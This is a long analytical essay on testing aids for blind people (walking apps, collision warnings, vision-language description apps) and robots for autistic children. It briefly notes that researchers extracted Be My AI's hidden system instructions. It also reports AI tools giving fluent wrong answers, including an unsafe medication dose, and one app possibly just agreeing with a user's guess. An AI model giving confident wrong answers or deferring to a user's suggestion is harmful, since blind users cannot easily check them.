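The last row is missing from the Harvard account. It is also missing from the headline of Azania (2026), in *Harvard smartphone app guides the blind faster, with fewer collisions*. The extra speed came from the outdoor path and the drop in collisions from the indoor course, where people were slower. Taking 17% longer to avoid two-fifths of the bumps may well be a good bargain. But walking more slowly might prevent some bumps by itself, and the researchers could check this by asking people to walk the course at the slower pace with only a cane. (Google Maps doesn't detect obstacles, so the indoor comparison was already close to a cane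 alone.)

The verbal corrections show how closely someone was supervising. If a person needed ten corrections with Google Maps, a 72% cut would still leave about three with Mobilio, and on an ordinary walk nobody is there to give them. Harvard SEAS also reports that Mobilio got people to the destination about as reliably as a human guide, though this result applies to the route they tested.

Testing on only one path is a bigger limitation than testing with only 14 people. I would expect a vision model to make mistakes when the place changes, and one path gives no idea of how results differ between places. The 14 walkers do give some idea of how the results vary from person to person.

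If the model recognises this pavement for one person, it probably does so for all 14. Testing another 100 people on the same dry path would not show whether the model mistakes wet cobbles for road, an error that would mislead all 14.

Liu and Slade say the app needs further work across more tasks, locations and weather conditions, and in extended community use. They plan more tests around Boston. The experience with Slade's earlier smart cane is one reason extended use matters. In Harvard SEAS's *Family history inspires accessibility research*, Liu says the cane was effective but heavy and expensive to build, so few people ended up using it.

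### A month at home with a collision warning

An older and simpler device has had a much more demanding test. Shrinivas Pundlik, Gang Luo and colleagues at Mass Eye and Ear, a hospital in Boston, sent blind and visually impaired people home with it for four weeks. Their paper, *Wearable Devices Can Reduce Collision Risk in Blind and Visually Impaired People* (*JAMA Ophthalmology*, 2021), describes a camera on the strap of a sling bag, a processor inside the bag and a vibrating band on each wrist. The software uses relative motion to estimate whether the wearer is about to hit something, and it ignores nearby objects that are not on a collision course. The left band vibrates for a hazard on the left, the right band for one on the right, and both for one straight ahead.

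The 31 participants had a median age of 61, so they were closer in age to most blind people than the typical participant in an accessibility study is. Modern Retina's *Researchers develop collision warning device for visually impaired patients* reports that 19 of them could at most tell light from dark. Twenty-eight used a long cane and three used a guide dog, and they kept using these aids during the trial.

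The device switched at random between an active mode and a silent mode, in which the camera and software kept working but the wristbands did not vibrate. Shaw reports in *Electronic Warning System for the Visually Impaired* that the researchers kept the schedule secret and told participants only that the device was a prototype and might not give warnings in some situations. Switching between modes allowed each person to serve as their own comparison, on their own streets. This design suits a small, varied group, because differences in sight, skill and neighbourhood would otherwise make the effect of the warnings hard to see.

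To count collisions, two reviewers watched video of the events the device had flagged, without knowing which mode it was in. They judged whether each event was a real hazard and whether the wearer touched it. The main measure was the number of contacts per 100 true hazards per hour, which adjusts for differences in how busy the places were and how long people walked. The analysis used 368 hours of video, an average of about 12 hours per person, or 25 minutes a day.

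The median was 13.8 in silent mode and 9.3 in active mode, a drop of 33%. After adjusting for eyesight, when the impairment began and history of falls, the researchers estimated the reduction at 37% (rate ratio 0.63, 95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.73). Six people reported eight minor adverse events, such as brushing against an object, and nobody reported a serious one. The trial was much too small to show whether the device prevents serious injuries.

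The 37% reduction in collisions applies only to hazards that the device detected, which Physician's Weekly lists among the trial's limitations. If such hazards account for 60% of a person's usual collisions, and the warnings change nothing else, the overall reduction would be about 22% (0.37 × 0.60). The warnings could also make wearers less careful about obstacles the software misses, and the trial would not count the extra collisions.

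The hospital's press release describes the 37% as a comparison with other mobility aids alone, but in silent mode people were also wearing a device they expected to warn them. If they had started to rely on it, the silent periods would have been more dangerous than their ordinary walks, and the trial would overstate the benefit. Physician's Weekly raises the opposite possibility, that collisions in silent mode made people more cautious. A few days with a device that participants knew was only a camera would have helped separate these effects.

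The published result may also leave out people who dropped out of the trial. Veeva's *Collision warning device for blind and visually impaired*, which appears to be a copy of the study's public registry entry, lists 49 participants, 18 more than the published result. The difference may be innocent, for example if some people enrolled but never took a device home. But if some gave up because the vibrations annoyed them, the 37% applies only to people willing to keep wearing the device.

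Even with these problems, this is far better evidence of benefit in daily life than a faster time on one path. It also gives some support to laboratory tests with intended users. The same group had earlier tried a collision-warning device on an obstacle course with 25 people who had tunnel vision or had lost half of their visual field. Today's Medical Developments reports that collisions fell by about 37% there too, with almost no change in walking speed. The figures are nearly identical partly by luck, since the participants and the measures differed, but both tests found fewer collisions.

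In an editorial quoted by Physician's Weekly, Gerald McGwin and Cynthia Owsley wrote that, to their knowledge, the trial was the first of its kind in everyday settings. They said such work is difficult because researchers spend long hours on video, interpret behaviour subjectively, struggle with faulty equipment and depend on participants who use the device inconsistently.

### Newer tests on streets and in buildings

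Other recent studies address some of the gaps in the Mobilio test. In *Comparison of the Effectiveness of Smart Vision Glasses*, Gogate, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) had blind students walk with a white cane alone and with a cane plus glasses that give spoken guidance, which is the comparison a cane user would want. *NavSight in the Wild* (2026) examines real-world outdoor use of a phone app for people with low vision. The app enhances their remaining sight, whereas most aids replace sight with sound or vibration.

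Measures still need to be chosen with care. NYU Langone Health describes a study in which 20 blind or low-vision people travelled faster and took fewer wrong turns with UNav, a navigation app, than with directions given in person. They also had better results for stops and cane contacts. Fewer wrong turns is clearly an improvement, but stops and cane contacts are harder to interpret because cane users find walls by touching them and may stop to listen. Fewer of either could mean that the guidance was smoother or that people were checking less. Pundlik and colleagues looked separately at contacts with the body, which fell by 36%.

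The home trial should now be easier to repeat. A phone worn on the chest already has the camera, processor and storage that once filled a sling bag, so an app like Mobilio could switch its obstacle warnings on and off at random and record what happens. The app would have to keep giving directions, because participants shouldn't be left lost in order to measure collisions.

### What blindfolded volunteers can and cannot show

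Trials like these need blind volunteers, who are scarce, so some designers start with stand-ins. *Can blindfolded users replace blind ones in product testing?*, by Qiu, Hu and colleagues, describes an early test in which 12 blindfolded people tried EyeWear, which uses spatial sound to help people locate objects. EyeWear was useful for finding objects, but people could not grasp them accurately enough. Designers can fix a fault like that before they recruit blind volunteers.

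Researchers can screen walking aids early in virtual reality, where collisions with obstacles don't injure participants. *Virtual reality as a means to explore assistive technologies* describes such tests of a belt, with simulated macular degeneration, diabetic retinopathy and glaucoma. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) describes a wearable aid that researchers tested with humanoid robots as well as with blind and partially sighted people.

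Sighted people may be reasonable substitutes for blind participants in some tasks. In *Use of an Indoor Navigation System by Sighted and Blind Travelers*, Giudice, Guenther and colleagues tested step-by-step spoken directions in a large university building. Blind and sighted participants did not reliably differ in how accurately they completed routes or how often they asked for help. This does not prove that the groups perform equally, but the result is plausible because the task depended heavily on understanding clear instructions.

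Blindfolded sighted people are less suitable substitutes for blind people when the task uses skills that blind people have practised for years. In *Blindness enhances auditory obstacle circumvention*, Kolarik, Scarfe and colleagues (2017) asked people to get around a tall panel by making clicks with their mouths and listening to the echoes. Eight blind people with no training in this technique had fewer collisions than blindfolded sighted people, moved faster, changed speed less often and detected the panel from further away. A designer who tested a sound-based aid only on blindfolded sighted people could easily overestimate how much help blind people need.

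However, all eight had lost their sight by the age of five. Most blind people are older adults, and many lost their sight late in life. Someone who went blind at 75 may have habits closer to those of a blindfolded novice than to those of a lifelong cane user, and may also have worse hearing and balance than the students who often volunteer. This is a reason to recruit recently blind older people rather than blindfolded young people.

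Testing with stand-ins can also lead designers to pick the wrong product. In *Cognitive Evaluation of Haptic and Audio Feedback in Short Range Navigation Tasks*, Martinez, Constantinescu and colleagues compared beeps through open headphones with vibrations in the handle of a cane. Participants walked a 20-metre course with eight chairs as obstacles, then rated the workload of each system on a standard questionnaire covering mental demand, effort, frustration and similar burdens.

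| Group | Workload with beeps | Workload with vibrations |
|---|---|---|
| Three white-cane users | 74.7% | 3.3% |
| Three blindfolded people | 32.6% | 56.6% |

The blindfolded participants preferred beeps, while the cane users preferred vibrations. Cane users already feel their way by touch, and they need their hearing to notice cars and other people. Each group had only three people, so the exact figures mean little. Everyone tried the beeps first, which may have made the vibrations seem easier, but the order was the same for both groups, so it probably doesn't explain by itself why their preferences differed. People completed the course with both systems, so a test that recorded only success would have missed this difference.

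The finding is relevant to Mobilio, which also uses beeps. Its 14 testers did better with its beeps than with Google Maps, but that comparison cannot show whether vibrations would have been less tiring or left them more attention for traffic.

Tests that simulate vision loss more realistically can still mislead. *A novel, wearable, electronic visual aid* reports on a belt that people wore while walking through a maze. Sighted people made significantly fewer errors with the belt when they wore one of three types of goggles that restricted their vision. Visually impaired people who still had a measurable field of vision also tended to make fewer errors. Those without one tended to make more, yet confidence rose across the whole visually impaired group. More confidence combined with more errors is dangerous in a walking aid, and the tests with goggles did not reveal this risk.

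Researchers also cannot apply a standard correction to results from blindfolded people, because blindfolded people can perform either worse or better than blind people. Qiu and colleagues cite a navigation test in which five blind people significantly outperformed five blindfolded ones. In their own experiments, which involved conversation instead of walking, the blindfolded participants had higher communication quality than the blind participants.

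Much less is known about how blind people and blindfolded sighted people judge risk. The walking experiments by Kolarik and Martinez and their colleagues used panels and chairs, not moving cars. Qiu and colleagues cite research suggesting that the initial shock of a blindfold leads sighted people to underestimate what blind people can do, so they may also misjudge which situations are dangerous. Blindfolded volunteers also know that a researcher will step in before a serious accident, so they may accept a gap in traffic that a blind commuter crossing alone would refuse. Researchers cannot ethically stage that choice with real cars, but they could study it in video of crossings that blind people already make, recorded with their consent by a camera like the one in the 2021 trial.

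## AI that describes scenes to blind people

Some apps describe a camera image in words, rather than in beeps as Mobilio does. A blind person photographs a fridge shelf, a letter or a hotel corridor, and the app reads out a description and answers questions about the photo. Researchers often score such descriptions automatically. These scores match people's opinions of ordinary captions fairly well, but one group found almost no relation between the scores and blind people's ratings.

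### How a photo becomes a sentence

These apps use a vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images. An image encoder converts the picture into lists of numbers. The language model takes these numbers and some text, such as a question, and writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time. It chooses each one based on how probable it is given the picture and the words so far. For video, the app sends a series of frames.

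Be My AI, the description feature of the phone app Be My Eyes, gives its model instructions that the user never hears. *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People* (2025) prints the ones its researchers extracted. They describe the user as blind and require the model to suggest the "Call a volunteer" button, which connects the user to a sighted person, whenever it is not sure that its answer is correct. This protects users only if the model has low confidence in its wrong answers.

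A correct answer can still be useless to someone who can't see. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025), blind and visually impaired people had to keep reminding the system about their sight because its answers often assumed they could see. In *Audo-Sight* (2026), eight legally blind people aged 41 to 74 tried another system and wanted continuous updates on long straight walks instead of a single instruction to walk straight. Someone who veers 5 degrees off course ends up more than 4 metres to one side after 50 metres.

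### How researchers score a description

The traditional method scores a description by how closely it resembles captions that people have written for the same picture, whether or not it helps. Kim, An and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, give the example of a caption about a car parked on the right side of the street. The caption may inform a sighted reader, but a blind pedestrian needs to know how to get past the car.

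Some metrics need no reference captions. CLIPScore uses a model that learned to match pictures with captions. It converts the picture into a vector **v** and the description into a vector **t**, and scores the match by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(**v**, **t**) = **v** · **t** / (‖**v**‖ ‖**t**‖)

Metrics like this are fast, but they cope badly with long text such as step-by-step directions.

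Question accuracy is the share of questions about pictures that a model answers correctly. VizWiz, the best-known test of this for blind users, uses photos and questions from blind people. It suits a question like "What is the expiry date?", but it doesn't measure how many words the user has to listen to besides the answer. It also pairs one photo with one question, while real conversations often involve several photos and questions.

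Developers can also ask a second model to act as judge. The judge receives the picture, the user's request and the answer, and returns a rating, for example from 0 to 100. It can handle long answers, but its ratings are only useful if they agree with those of the people the answers are for. Researchers check this with Kendall's tau. They take every pair of descriptions and count the pairs that the judge and the people put in the same order (*C*) and in opposite orders (*D*). Ignoring ties,

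τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. At 0.10, the judge ranks 55% of pairs in the same order as people do, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### Eight blind raters and many sighted ones

Kim and colleagues compared several standard metrics with ratings from blind and low-vision people. They used a version of Kendall's tau that accounts for the many ties a short rating scale produces.

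| Metric | Agreement with people's ratings of general captions | Agreement with blind and low-vision people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.52 | −0.02 |
| LongCLIP | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| BLIP | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| BLIP after further training by Kim and colleagues | 0.54 | 0.10 |

A version of CLIPScore that also takes the user's request into account did even worse, at −0.05. Further training on 11,200 pairs of structured and unstructured descriptions from GPT-4o mini (last row) raised BLIP's agreement with blind people only from 0.101 to 0.103.

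The second column of figures comes from very few people, and their overall scores clustered around 4, which makes any ranking noisy. They also differed in how much detail they wanted, so no single score could have matched them all. Still, these results don't justify using the standard metrics to choose a system for blind pedestrians.

Blind people took part in only some stages of the work:

| Stage | Who did it |
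|---|---|
| Selecting 1,152 photos from existing collections | Two of the researchers |
| Writing requests, such as entering a named shop | GPT-4o mini, with 24 sighted people as filters |
| Rating the first descriptions | Six blind or low-vision people |
| Rating revised descriptions | Four blind or low-vision people, including two from the first round |
| Scoring descriptions for the test set | 25 sighted people |
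| Scoring about 1,570 training examples | GPT-4o mini |

GPT-4o mini was therefore a simulated user, much like the simulated patients in tests of medical chatbots, although the blind participants later checked the quality of its requests. The eight participants were seven men and one woman, and seven of the eight were between 48 and 55. All had lost their sight by the age of 20, so nobody who lost their sight in old age helped set the criteria.

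Even this small group changed the design. They preferred a short overview followed by specific details, with distances in metres or steps, over unstructured text with generic warnings about cars. They also preferred human-edited descriptions, though they didn't know which ones had been edited.

In the first round, participants rated how afraid a description would make them and whether they could act on it. Sighted people cannot judge this for a blind person, so in the larger test Kim and colleagues had sighted raters use the photo to judge whether the directions and distances were right, whether the advice was safe, and whether the description included anything that wasn't there. This is a sensible use of sighted raters, but it leaves out part of what makes directions useful. In *Generating Contextually-Relevant Navigation Instructions for Blind and Low Vision People* (2024), another small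 study, blind and low-vision participants rated instructions as less useful than sighted participants did. One found the language model's instructions wordy or condescending.

Blind raters can't check a description against the photo, and a wrong walking direction that reassures them is more dangerous than no direction. The first-round descriptions reduced participants' fear. When sighted annotators later checked a larger set, they found frequent errors in direction and distance, and almost 1,000 responses with hallucinations, meaning invented or otherwise unsupported content. The two groups rated different descriptions, so the ones that reduced fear may have been more accurate.

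One response that Kim and colleagues present as improved includes an instruction to turn right in the 10 o'clock direction, which is to the left. A blind listener could catch that contradiction, but no listener could tell from the words alone whether the next instruction, to walk straight for five to seven steps, gives the right distance.

The evaluator that Kim and colleagues propose, VL-GUIDE-S, changes how a judge produces its scores. Most model judges write out their verdict word by word. VL-GUIDE-S adds a layer to a vision-language model that outputs a single number directly. In a second stage, a simple linear formula predicts separate scores for qualities such as safety, conciseness and accuracy of direction:

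**ŷ** = *W***z** + **b**

Here **z** is the model's internal summary of the picture, request and answer, **ŷ** is the list of predicted scores, and *W* and **b** are learned in training. One conventional judge took 90 hours to score 14,000 samples, while the new design took about two hours, a 97.8% reduction. On general captions, its scores agreed with people's about as well as those of a judge based on GPT-4o.

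VL-GUIDE-S is a less convincing substitute for blind people's opinions. Its second stage was trained on GPT-4o mini's scores, and the main test sets that Kim and colleagues built for it contain sighted people's judgements. They say its performance on this specialised material is still limited. A developer could reasonably use it to discard bad descriptions before a user study, but tuning a product to maximise its score would be riskier, because the score is a proxy two steps removed from the eight people who inspired it.

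### Counting chairs and finding a free seat

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Use of VLMs for Navigation Assistance for People with Blindness*, asked models how many chairs were in a photo, which of two chairs was closer, and whether any seat was free, repeating each question 100 times per model and photo. These questions have factual answers, so no judge was needed to score them. The researchers also asked five of the models for directions to a vacant chair in 13 scenes, and two graduate students marked whether the destination, the route and the obstacle warnings were right.

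| Model | Counting | Closer chair | Free seat | Destination | Route | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 100% | 80% | 81% | 92% | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 57% | 20% | 85% | 87% | 82% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 67% | 63% | 30% | 13% | 64% |
| Llava-onevision-qwen | 76% | 78% | 22% | 40% | 38% | 62% |
| Llava-v1.6-mistral | 44% | 62% | 22% | 66% | 67% | 74% |

The averages don't show failures that a user would encounter repeatedly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right every time on six of the eight counting photos and wrong every time on the other two. In one of those two, it counted two chairs instead of three in all 100 attempts. GPT-4o scored at least 95% on four of the five free-seat scenes, but it was right only 7% of the time on the fifth, which had a backpack hanging off the chair and a laptop nearby.

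The last three columns also make the models look better than they are, because a user needs all three parts to be right at once. For GPT-4o, the share of answers with all three parts right must be between 57% (0.81 + 0.92 + 0.84 − 2) and 81%. In the distance test, a model could also get credit for answering that the orange chair was closer. Li and colleagues counted such answers as correct but suboptimal, since "left" or "right" would be more useful to a blind person.

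These models are all several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. Repeating each question and changing one detail of the scene at a time is still a good way to find weaknesses. Newer models might pass every item, but the test would still leave out the user, since Li and colleagues describe no blind participants. Nobody walked to a chair during the test, which used a fixed camera and had students mark the text.

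### Ten days with Be My AI

In *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles to understand*, Mirchandani (October 2026) reported a University of Maryland finding that Be My AI often gives blind users lengthy answers instead of the specific information they need. The study, *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao et al., 2026), appeared at the CHI conference in April.

Eleven blind people aged 25 to 57 completed the study, four of them totally blind and seven legally blind. They first practised with the app in a laboratory, on tasks such as finding an exit door. They then used it in daily life for ten days, aiming for at least 25 conversations each, and discussed some of these conversations in an interview. The researchers collected 55 conversations from the laboratory and 363 from daily life.

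In daily life, the median conversation contained 10 words from the user and 160 from the app. In the laboratory, the medians were 20 and 242. A screen reader takes about a minute to read 160 words aloud at ordinary speaking speed, though many people set theirs to talk faster.

Much of this length came from the app's design. Be My AI did not accept a question with the first photo, so it began by describing the whole scene. Six of the eleven participants considered this a critical limitation. One was looking for her keys and had her question ready before she took the picture. Another wanted to know how much protein a product contained without hearing the rest of the label. A third was searching for her TV remote and wished the app would just tell her it wasn't in the photo, so she could take another. A metric based on reference captions would probably give the answer she wanted a low score,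 because that answer describes almost nothing in the picture.

Shorter answers would not suit everyone all the time. In the unfamiliar laboratory, participants valued detail because it helped them build a mental map of the room. About 10% of conversations in daily life ended after the first description, and nearly all of those users had what they wanted. Several participants suggested ways to vary the length, such as a button for when they were in a hurry or a summary first with details on request.

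The photos were often a bigger problem than the app's answers. One participant couldn't get a readable picture of a bottle after trying many angles and distances. The app gave generic advice, such as to hold the camera steady, when the participant needed to know which way to move it. Kim and colleagues had kept only photos that sighted annotators could make out, and Li and colleagues had fixed the camera in place, so neither test included the step of getting a readable photo.

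Participants in the diary study also asked about different things than GPT-4o mini did in Kim and colleagues' test. About 40% of their conversations included requests for more description and 20% included requests to read text, while fewer than 10% involved locating something. They asked about the colour of cushions and clothes, whereas Kim and colleagues had instructed GPT-4o mini to leave colour out of its requests, which makes sense in a test of walking directions. The diary study also can't show how much people want such directions, because under its terms of service Be My AI is not a mobility aid. But a high score for walking directions doesn't establish that a system meets blind people's needs in general.

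The study is better evidence of how the app fits into people's lives than of how often it is wrong. Most conversations took place indoors, in familiar surroundings and without time pressure. The target of 25 conversations may have prompted some that would not otherwise have happened, and the study did not compare the app with a sighted volunteer. Participants considered 83% of the conversations with short follow-ups successful, but someone who believed a wrong answer would also have reported success.

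Direct feedback was unreliable too. When the researchers asked participants to practise one-word feedback in the laboratory, eight said things like "helpful" or "great", although some of them had not found the description helpful enough. One couldn't find the door using the app's answers. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues suspect that people wanted to be positive about the technology they were testing. If a company trained its model on thumbs-up ratings, the same politeness would bias the training data.

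### Why a fluent mistake is hard to catch

A blind person has to check a description using touch, prior knowledge, another app or another person, whereas a sighted person can glance at the scene. When older text-reading software fails, it often produces gibberish, which alerts the user to the error. A vision-language model generates probable sentences, so its mistakes tend to sound like correct answers.

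Participants in the Maryland study mostly caught mistakes that were implausible. Be My AI gave "February 2024" as the expiry date on a bag of salad, and the user knew it couldn't be that old. A date that was wrong by three days would have seemed plausible. A few participants did accept wrong answers, typically about complicated layouts such as microwave panels and washing machine knobs, which were hard to check.

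SmarterArticles' *When Help Makes Things Up* (2026) quotes a more dangerous case from a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind. A participant asked an AI tool how to use a medicine, and the tool's answer was to chew four tablets twice a day. The participant noticed the error because the medicine was topical and came in a tube. If the package had contained tablets, the same answer could have caused an overdose.

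People have developed their own ways to check the AI's answers, but some are weaker than they seem. One participant in the Maryland study became more confident when repeated questions produced the same answer. That can mislead, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same wrong count 100 times. Another participant doubted a price of $699.90 for a dog bed and asked whether it was $69.99. Be My AI then gave the corrected price, but the researchers could not tell whether it had re-examined the image or just agreed with the user.

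Comparing two apps is better if they fail for different reasons. If each misreads 1 label in 20 and their errors are independent, both will misread 1 label in 400. But if their errors have the same cause, such as a crease in the label or a shared underlying model, both could misread as many as 1 in 20.

For medication, several participants preferred to ask a sighted person. This is the safest of these checks, but it gives up some of the independence the app is meant to provide. It also requires the user to know when to be suspicious. One participant who was new to this kind of system said she had no problem trusting AI, partly because of the results she was seeing. Ten days may be too short for a new user to learn which results to doubt.

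### Missing warnings and reliability cues

According to the news report *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* (2026), a review in *Biomedical Engineering Letters* found that major commercial visual aids do not prioritize safety by interrupting to warn users of hazards, and do not indicate how reliable each output is. The review proposes a framework in which the device adapts to the user's task.

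A hazard interruption would cut off whatever the app is reading out, such as a shop sign, to warn the user of a step down. An app that only examines photos the user takes cannot do this, because it receives no images in between. The collision-warning device from the Boston home trial monitored the path continuously, but it only vibrated. Combining continuous monitoring with spoken descriptions is an obvious next step, though false alarms would then interrupt speech the user wanted to hear.

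A reliability cue would show the user how far to trust a particular answer, for example that the app's reading of a medicine's name is reliable but its reading of the dose is not. Be My AI's instruction to suggest a volunteer is a crude version. A more precise cue would help only if it were calibrated, so that about 95% of the answers marked 95% certain were correct. If 20 out of 100 label readings marked this way were wrong, the cue could do more harm than having none, because careful people would trust it and stop checking.

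## Robots for autistic people

The shortage of testers is less severe for robots for autistic people than for walking aids. Autistic people, mostly children, have taken part in well over a hundred studies of these robots, but other people have usually decided what the robots are for. Spiel, Frauenberger and colleagues (2019), in *Agency of Autistic Children in Technology Research*, reviewed technologies for autistic children and concluded that the children had become a "secondary audience" for purposes set by others. Testing a robot with autistic children can show that it achieves its goal, but not that the children want that goal or will want it as adults.

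### A typical session

A typical session involves a child, a therapist and a small robot, often a humanoid called NAO. Vagnetti, Di Nuovo and colleagues reviewed 174 studies from a clinical point of view in *Social Robots* (2024). In one game they describe, a robot called Cozmo looks at one of two light-up cubes, the therapist asks the child which one, and Cozmo reacts to the answer. The game trains joint attention, the ability to attend to the same thing as someone else, for example by following their gaze. In other games the child copies the robot's movements or waits for a turn. The robot may have little intelligence of its own, as in one trial where the therapist controlled NAO from an iPad.

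Researchers usually film the sessions. They count how often the child makes eye contact, follows someone's gaze or copies a movement correctly. Some also ask parents to fill in questionnaires about social behaviour. Engagement is a looser measure. In one home study, annotators marked a child as engaged when the child paid full attention, responded to the robot immediately or turned to someone in the room for guidance.

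High engagement doesn't necessarily mean better learning. Vagnetti and colleagues found that autistic children tended to be more interested in a robot than in a human partner, but results differed across studies on whether they performed better with the robot or the human. In one joint-attention study, the children were more interested in the robot but spent less time looking at the target.

### What "nearly 90%" counts

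In *Are Robots Ready to Deliver Autism Inclusion?* (2024), Naba Rizvi and colleagues analysed 142 papers from 2016 to 2022 that named autistic people as a robot's end users. They classified the papers by whether they presented autism as a disorder to treat (the medical model) or a difference to accommodate (the social model), according to UC San Diego's *Computer Science Researchers Are Getting it Wrong When it Comes to Autism*. Under the social model, a robot might offer company or entertainment instead of therapy. About 93.5% of the papers followed the medical model. In 91 papers (64%), humanoid or animal-like robots taught social skills.

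Rizvi, who is autistic, says that nearly 90% of researchers who develop robots for autistic people did not ask autistic people whether they need such robots. The university describes this as a share of researchers, but the study analysed papers, so the figure is probably a share of papers. It measures whether autistic people were consulted about the need for a robot, not whether they took part in testing it, so a trial with 70 autistic children would count towards the 90% if nobody had asked autistic people whether they wanted such a robot.

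The figure is an imperfect measure of neglect because it comes from a review of papers, and some engineers may have talked to autistic adults without writing about it. It also counts robots for toddlers in the same way as robots for adults, although only the adults could have answered the question directly. But autistic adults were once autistic toddlers, so researchers building for toddlers could still have asked them.

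### Ranked 24th of 25

*Love, Joy, and Autism Robots* (Hundt, Ohlson and colleagues, 2024) examined 12 reviews of autism robots published since 2020. It found that the main aim was to make autistic people conform to non-autistic social norms, and compared this aim with what autistic people want from research.

The ranking they used comes from *What are the autism research priorities of autistic adults in Scotland?* (Cage, Crompton and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 225 autistic adults. Mental health and well-being ranked first, followed by diagnosis, support services, non-autistic people's knowledge and attitudes, and issues affecting autistic women. "Treatments and interventions" ranked 24th out of 25.

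That category is much broader than robots. It includes social skills training and applied behaviour analysis, a controversial group of behavioural treatments. People might also rank treatment research low because it already gets a lot of money, and still welcome a robot that helped them. The respondents were adults in one country, while most of the robots are for children.

Even so, the ranking is good evidence that researchers can't assume there is demand for these robots. Of the reviews that Hundt and colleagues discuss, only one seriously considered autistic people's own priorities. Their paper is openly polemical (it includes a parody in which non-autistic people have the disorder), but they don't reject robots altogether and want researchers to design them for autistic people's top priorities and test them against alternatives without a robot.

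### The case for robot therapy

Supporters of robot therapy point out that therapy for an autistic child can take several hours a day for months or years, and that a child who has lost interest will not learn much. Daniel David, a Romanian psychologist quoted in *UBB researchers show how to use robots in therapy for autistic children* (Năstase, 2026), argues that robots can keep children engaged for that long. He describes the robot as a tool for the therapist, not a replacement, and says the aim is for the child to live as independently as possible.

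David and colleagues (2025) ran the largest recent test, two randomised trials reported in *Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder*. In the first, 69 children had 12 sessions in a clinic, two a week. In the second, 63 children had five sessions with a simpler, portable set-up meant for schools and homes. In both trials, robot-assisted and conventional therapy produced equivalent results for skills such as imitation, joint attention and turn-taking. Children in the clinic trial were significantly more engaged with the robot.

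Equivalence is a stronger finding than a failure to detect a difference, because researchers decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and claim equivalence only if the confidence interval rules out anything larger. But matching conventional therapy doesn't show that either therapy works, because young children change a lot in six weeks and neither trial had an untreated group. A human supervised the sessions, according to Byford's *Robot-assisted therapy may help kids with autism*, so the robot didn't free up the therapist. Its advantage was therefore engagement, and five or twelve sessions are too few to test whether engagement would last for years.

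Other trials also found that adding a robot improved outcomes. Van den Berk-Smeekens, de Korte and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 73 children, aged 3 to 8, to a social-communication therapy, the same therapy with a robot, or their usual treatment. The robot group improved most in social communication, according to the review *Social Humanoid Robots for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders*. The review also describes a trial with 14 children in which group therapy worked better with the NAO robot than without it. Comparing the same therapy with and without a robot is a good way to judge what the robot adds.

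In *Enhancing Communication in Minimally Verbal Autistic Children* (2025), all 37 children completed 12 sessions, and more of them improved with the NAO robot than with conventional rehabilitation. Therapists recorded no adverse events or signs of discomfort. This suggests the children weren't obviously distressed, but a therapist can easily miss discomfort in a child who can't describe it.

Few of these results show how long the gains last. One exception is a trial summarised in *Information and communication technologies-based interventions for children with autism spectrum conditions*. Twelve children acted out plays with robots and human experimenters over nine weeks, while 11 others waited their turn. A month after the last session, the first group initiated more joint attention, and their parents reported milder social difficulties. The parents knew whether their child had taken part,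 so their ratings are weaker evidence than the joint-attention result.

The combined evidence is still uncertain. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (2026) pooled five randomised trials with 151 autistic children and estimated an effect on social communication of 0.45 standard deviations in favour of robots. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 1.42, which is compatible with a large benefit or a moderate harm. The trials also used different measures, from eye contact to parents' questionnaires, so the average is hard to interpret.

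*Assisted Robots in Therapies for Children with Autism in Early Childhood* describes a randomised trial of joint-attention games with 20 very young children. Performance got significantly better in some cases and worse in others, which suggests that such robots don't suit all young autistic children.

Vagnetti and colleagues found that most of the 58 intervention studies in their review reported positive results. But about two-fifths of the studies in their table had fewer than ten autistic participants, and the largest had 73. Small studies are easier to publish when their results are good, so the literature probably overstates how well the robots work.

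### Forty-one days at home

*Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children with Autism* (Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which 17 children aged 3 to 7 had a robot called Kiwi at home for an average of 41 days. Kiwi posed as a space explorer who needed help getting back to its planet, and the children helped by playing maths games on a tablet. The software adjusted the difficulty and the hints to each child. Nobody from the research team ran the sessions, and families could switch the robot on and off as they liked.

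The 16 children who took the final test gained about 7 points on each of two standard maths scales, on which 100 is roughly average. Normal development probably explains little of this, because the scales compare children with national norms. However, the study had no comparison group, so the gains could have come from the full-time education or therapy that all the children were also receiving, or from practice, since they had taken the same kind of test a few weeks before. The final test took place when the robot left, so it doesn't show whether the gains lasted.

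The children were engaged about 65% of the time, with no significant decline over the month, so the robot's appeal was not just novelty. But because of technical problems, only seven of the 17 children had enough usable video and audio.

Maths is a less contentious goal than eye contact because children don't have to hide being autistic to learn it. But a study focused on maths can't show whether children get on better with people. A similar month-long deployment tried to measure that. Twelve families used a robot called Jibo for 30 minutes a day, playing games about social situations and other people's perspectives. Clabaugh and colleagues report that the children's attention skills with adults improved even when the robot was absent. Vagnetti and colleagues list no comparison group for that study, so it is encouraging but weak evidence that the skills carried over.

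### Taking the robot away

Removing the robot is a more direct test of carry-over. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, recruited 40 autistic children aged 5 to 9 who already had Qrobot, a penguin-shaped consumer robot that talks, tells stories and runs quizzes. They randomly assigned half the families to keep using it and the other half to put it out of sight for eight weeks. The table gives average scores at the start and end.

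| Measure | Who supplied it | Kept the robot | Robot removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social motivation (higher is better) | Guardian | 35.1 → 30.2 | 32.8 → 41.2 |
| Reading emotions from photos of eyes, out of 28 | Child, in a test | 13.8 → 13.3 | 13.8 → 16.6 |
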